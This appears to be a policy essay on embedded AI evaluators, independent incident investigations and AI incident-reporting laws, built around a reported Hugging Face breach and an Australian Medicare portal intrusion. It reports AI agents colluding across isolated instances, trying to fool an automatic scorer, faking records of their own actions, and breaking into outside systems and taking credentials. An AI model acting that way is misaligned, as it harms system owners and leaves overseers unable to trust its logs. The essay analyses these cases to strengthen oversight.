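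Anthropic has promised more than the accord calls for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, commits it to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

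METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove a few limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

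UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is also allowed to describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it considers the removal justified. These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, in the lowest of three tiers, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need permission, but only METR had the fullest access in October.

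Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people will miss a great deal, and a report that finds no problems should not be taken as proof that the whole company has none. But they can be useful without reading everything. If they choose which training runs and safety decisions to examine, and Anthropic can't predict the choice, staff have a reason to handle all of them properly.

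The comparison with banks is weaker on independence. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, whereas Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but METR still needs the company's goodwill to continue the work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation on both audits and embedded evaluators. Such legislation could remove this weakness if developers couldn't end the access. It would also place a burden on Anthropic's rivals that Anthropic already bears.

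OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In mid-October, when METR's team was already working at Anthropic, UA.News still described OpenAI's plan as a promise.

### What outsiders added after the Hugging Face incident

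OpenAI has let outsiders investigate a serious failure. In July 2026, agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models had done it. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion in its own systems, but only OpenAI had the records that explained it.

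Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined some of those records. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

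The investigators found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious experiments. The finding still matters to auditors who plan to rely on a developer's logs, because a model that can alter its own record can mislead the developer too.

The investigators' visits to OpenAI show how much depends on who selects the evidence. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators returned twice, for six days in total, and later received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They checked whether this set was complete by tracing 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95%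 of the board's activity. They had to revise their report substantially after each return visit, so a report based on only the first two days would have been considerably worse.

The outside assessment also informed OpenAI's own analysis, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in as an adviser, checked other key findings.

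But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which it had added. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its planned remedies or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

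They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, or search the company's infrastructure directly. They could request more data, and OpenAI provided some. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, though the investigators could tell readers that this information was missing. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts.

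The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. But without it, they could not have covered as much in six days. Illinois's auditors and METR's team at Anthropic will face the same difficulty if they have to read millions of words of machine-written records.

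OpenAI disclosed some of the most damaging facts in its own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so nobody outside the company can say whether its list of missed warnings is complete.

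A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law require this after sufficiently severe incidents. METR has also asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

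A quick, narrow investigation is still useful, since this one gave the public a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack. But the company under investigation decided which questions could wait. A law could set in advance the minimum questions that a quick investigation must answer, and leave the later, slower inquiry to a regulator.

### What developers must report, and when

No law required OpenAI to invite METR and Redwood, but several laws now require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. Each law narrowly defines which incidents must be reported.

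| Law | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
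| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | When the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | When the developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | Emergency-management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | When the developer learns that its model was involved | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

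California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) sets out that state's deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions closely follow those of the other two states. Wright gives the EU's reporting deadline as 15 days, which is the longest of the code's limits.

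The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, so it would count as an incident under SB 53 only if a model deceived its developer. There is a reasonable argument that this happened, since the agents faked records of their actions and SB 53 exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, while this test was about hacking. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and the company could dispute that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. If an attack by 700 agents is borderline, many smaller incidents will fall outside the definition.

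### The Australian portal

In one such incident, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent was an internal test version without the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the agent could not find the figure, it broke into the portal, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind. OpenAI says the agent took no records about individual patients.

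The company discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It told Services Australia on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month.

The Australian location would not exempt OpenAI from the state laws. They apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the event probably did not meet the definition in SB 53, and it probably would not meet those in New York or Illinois either. Nobody died or was injured, and the event was nowhere near the scale of a catastrophic risk. The agent broke into someone else's system, but no published account suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

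The EU's rules come closer to covering this incident. Breaking into the portal and taking login credentials could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, although the portal was not obviously critical infrastructure and its operation was not irreversibly disrupted. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because no patient records were involved, and that the duty does not extend to an internal test model it never put on the European market.

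Suppose, though, that every definition covered the event, every law was in force, and OpenAI learned of it on 15 August.

| Rule | Would the event count? | Deadline | Days from the deadline to 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 30 August | 11 |
| New York, 72 hours | Probably not | 18 August | 23 |
| Illinois, 72 hours | Probably not | 18 August | 23 |
| EU code, five days for a cybersecurity breach | Arguably | 20 August | 21 |
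| EU code, 15 days for harm to property or fundamental rights | Probably not | 30 August | 11 |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines if it had reported to the authorities on the day it told Services Australia. Its models had also accessed the sites of other agencies, and it told two of them even later: the New South Wales crime-statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI has admitted that it should have given an earlier warning.

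Meeting the deadlines might not have helped Australia. The reports would have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union, and none of the four reporting duties requires the developer to warn the organisation whose system its model entered. Services Australia needed to change the stolen credentials, so a prompt message from OpenAI would have helped it more than a report to a Californian emergency office. Ordinary data-breach laws sometimes require such a warning, but they mostly concern personal information.

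A better rule would require developers to notify the owner of any outside system if their model took non-public data or credentials from it without permission, even if no one was hurt. Developers might object that they would have to report many trivial events, since agents often probe websites during ordinary tasks. The Australian cases suggest the threshold would filter out some of these. It would cover the Medicare portal and the crime bureau, where a model retrieved system settings and logs. It would probably not cover the Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents tried to get around access controls but seem to have downloaded only public material.

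The longest delay came before any reporting deadline would have started. The agent entered the portal 58 days before 15 August, the assumed date of discovery, and OpenAI messaged Services Australia 26 days after that date. OpenAI found the activity only because another incident had prompted it to look through old training runs. A deadline that starts on discovery does not shorten the time before discovery, and it slightly favours careless companies over careful ones, because a company that never reviews its records never has anything to report.

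Legislators could start the reporting deadline from when the developer should have known about the incident, though regulators would find that hard to prove without seeing the logs. Legislators could also require developers to search their training run records for unauthorised access at fixed intervals. Embedded evaluators could then check that the searches took place and run some of their own. The Hugging Face investigators had no chance to do that for the Australian break-in, which happened eight days before the start of the period OpenAI had given them. OpenAI already knew about the break-in by the time the investigators published on 26 August.
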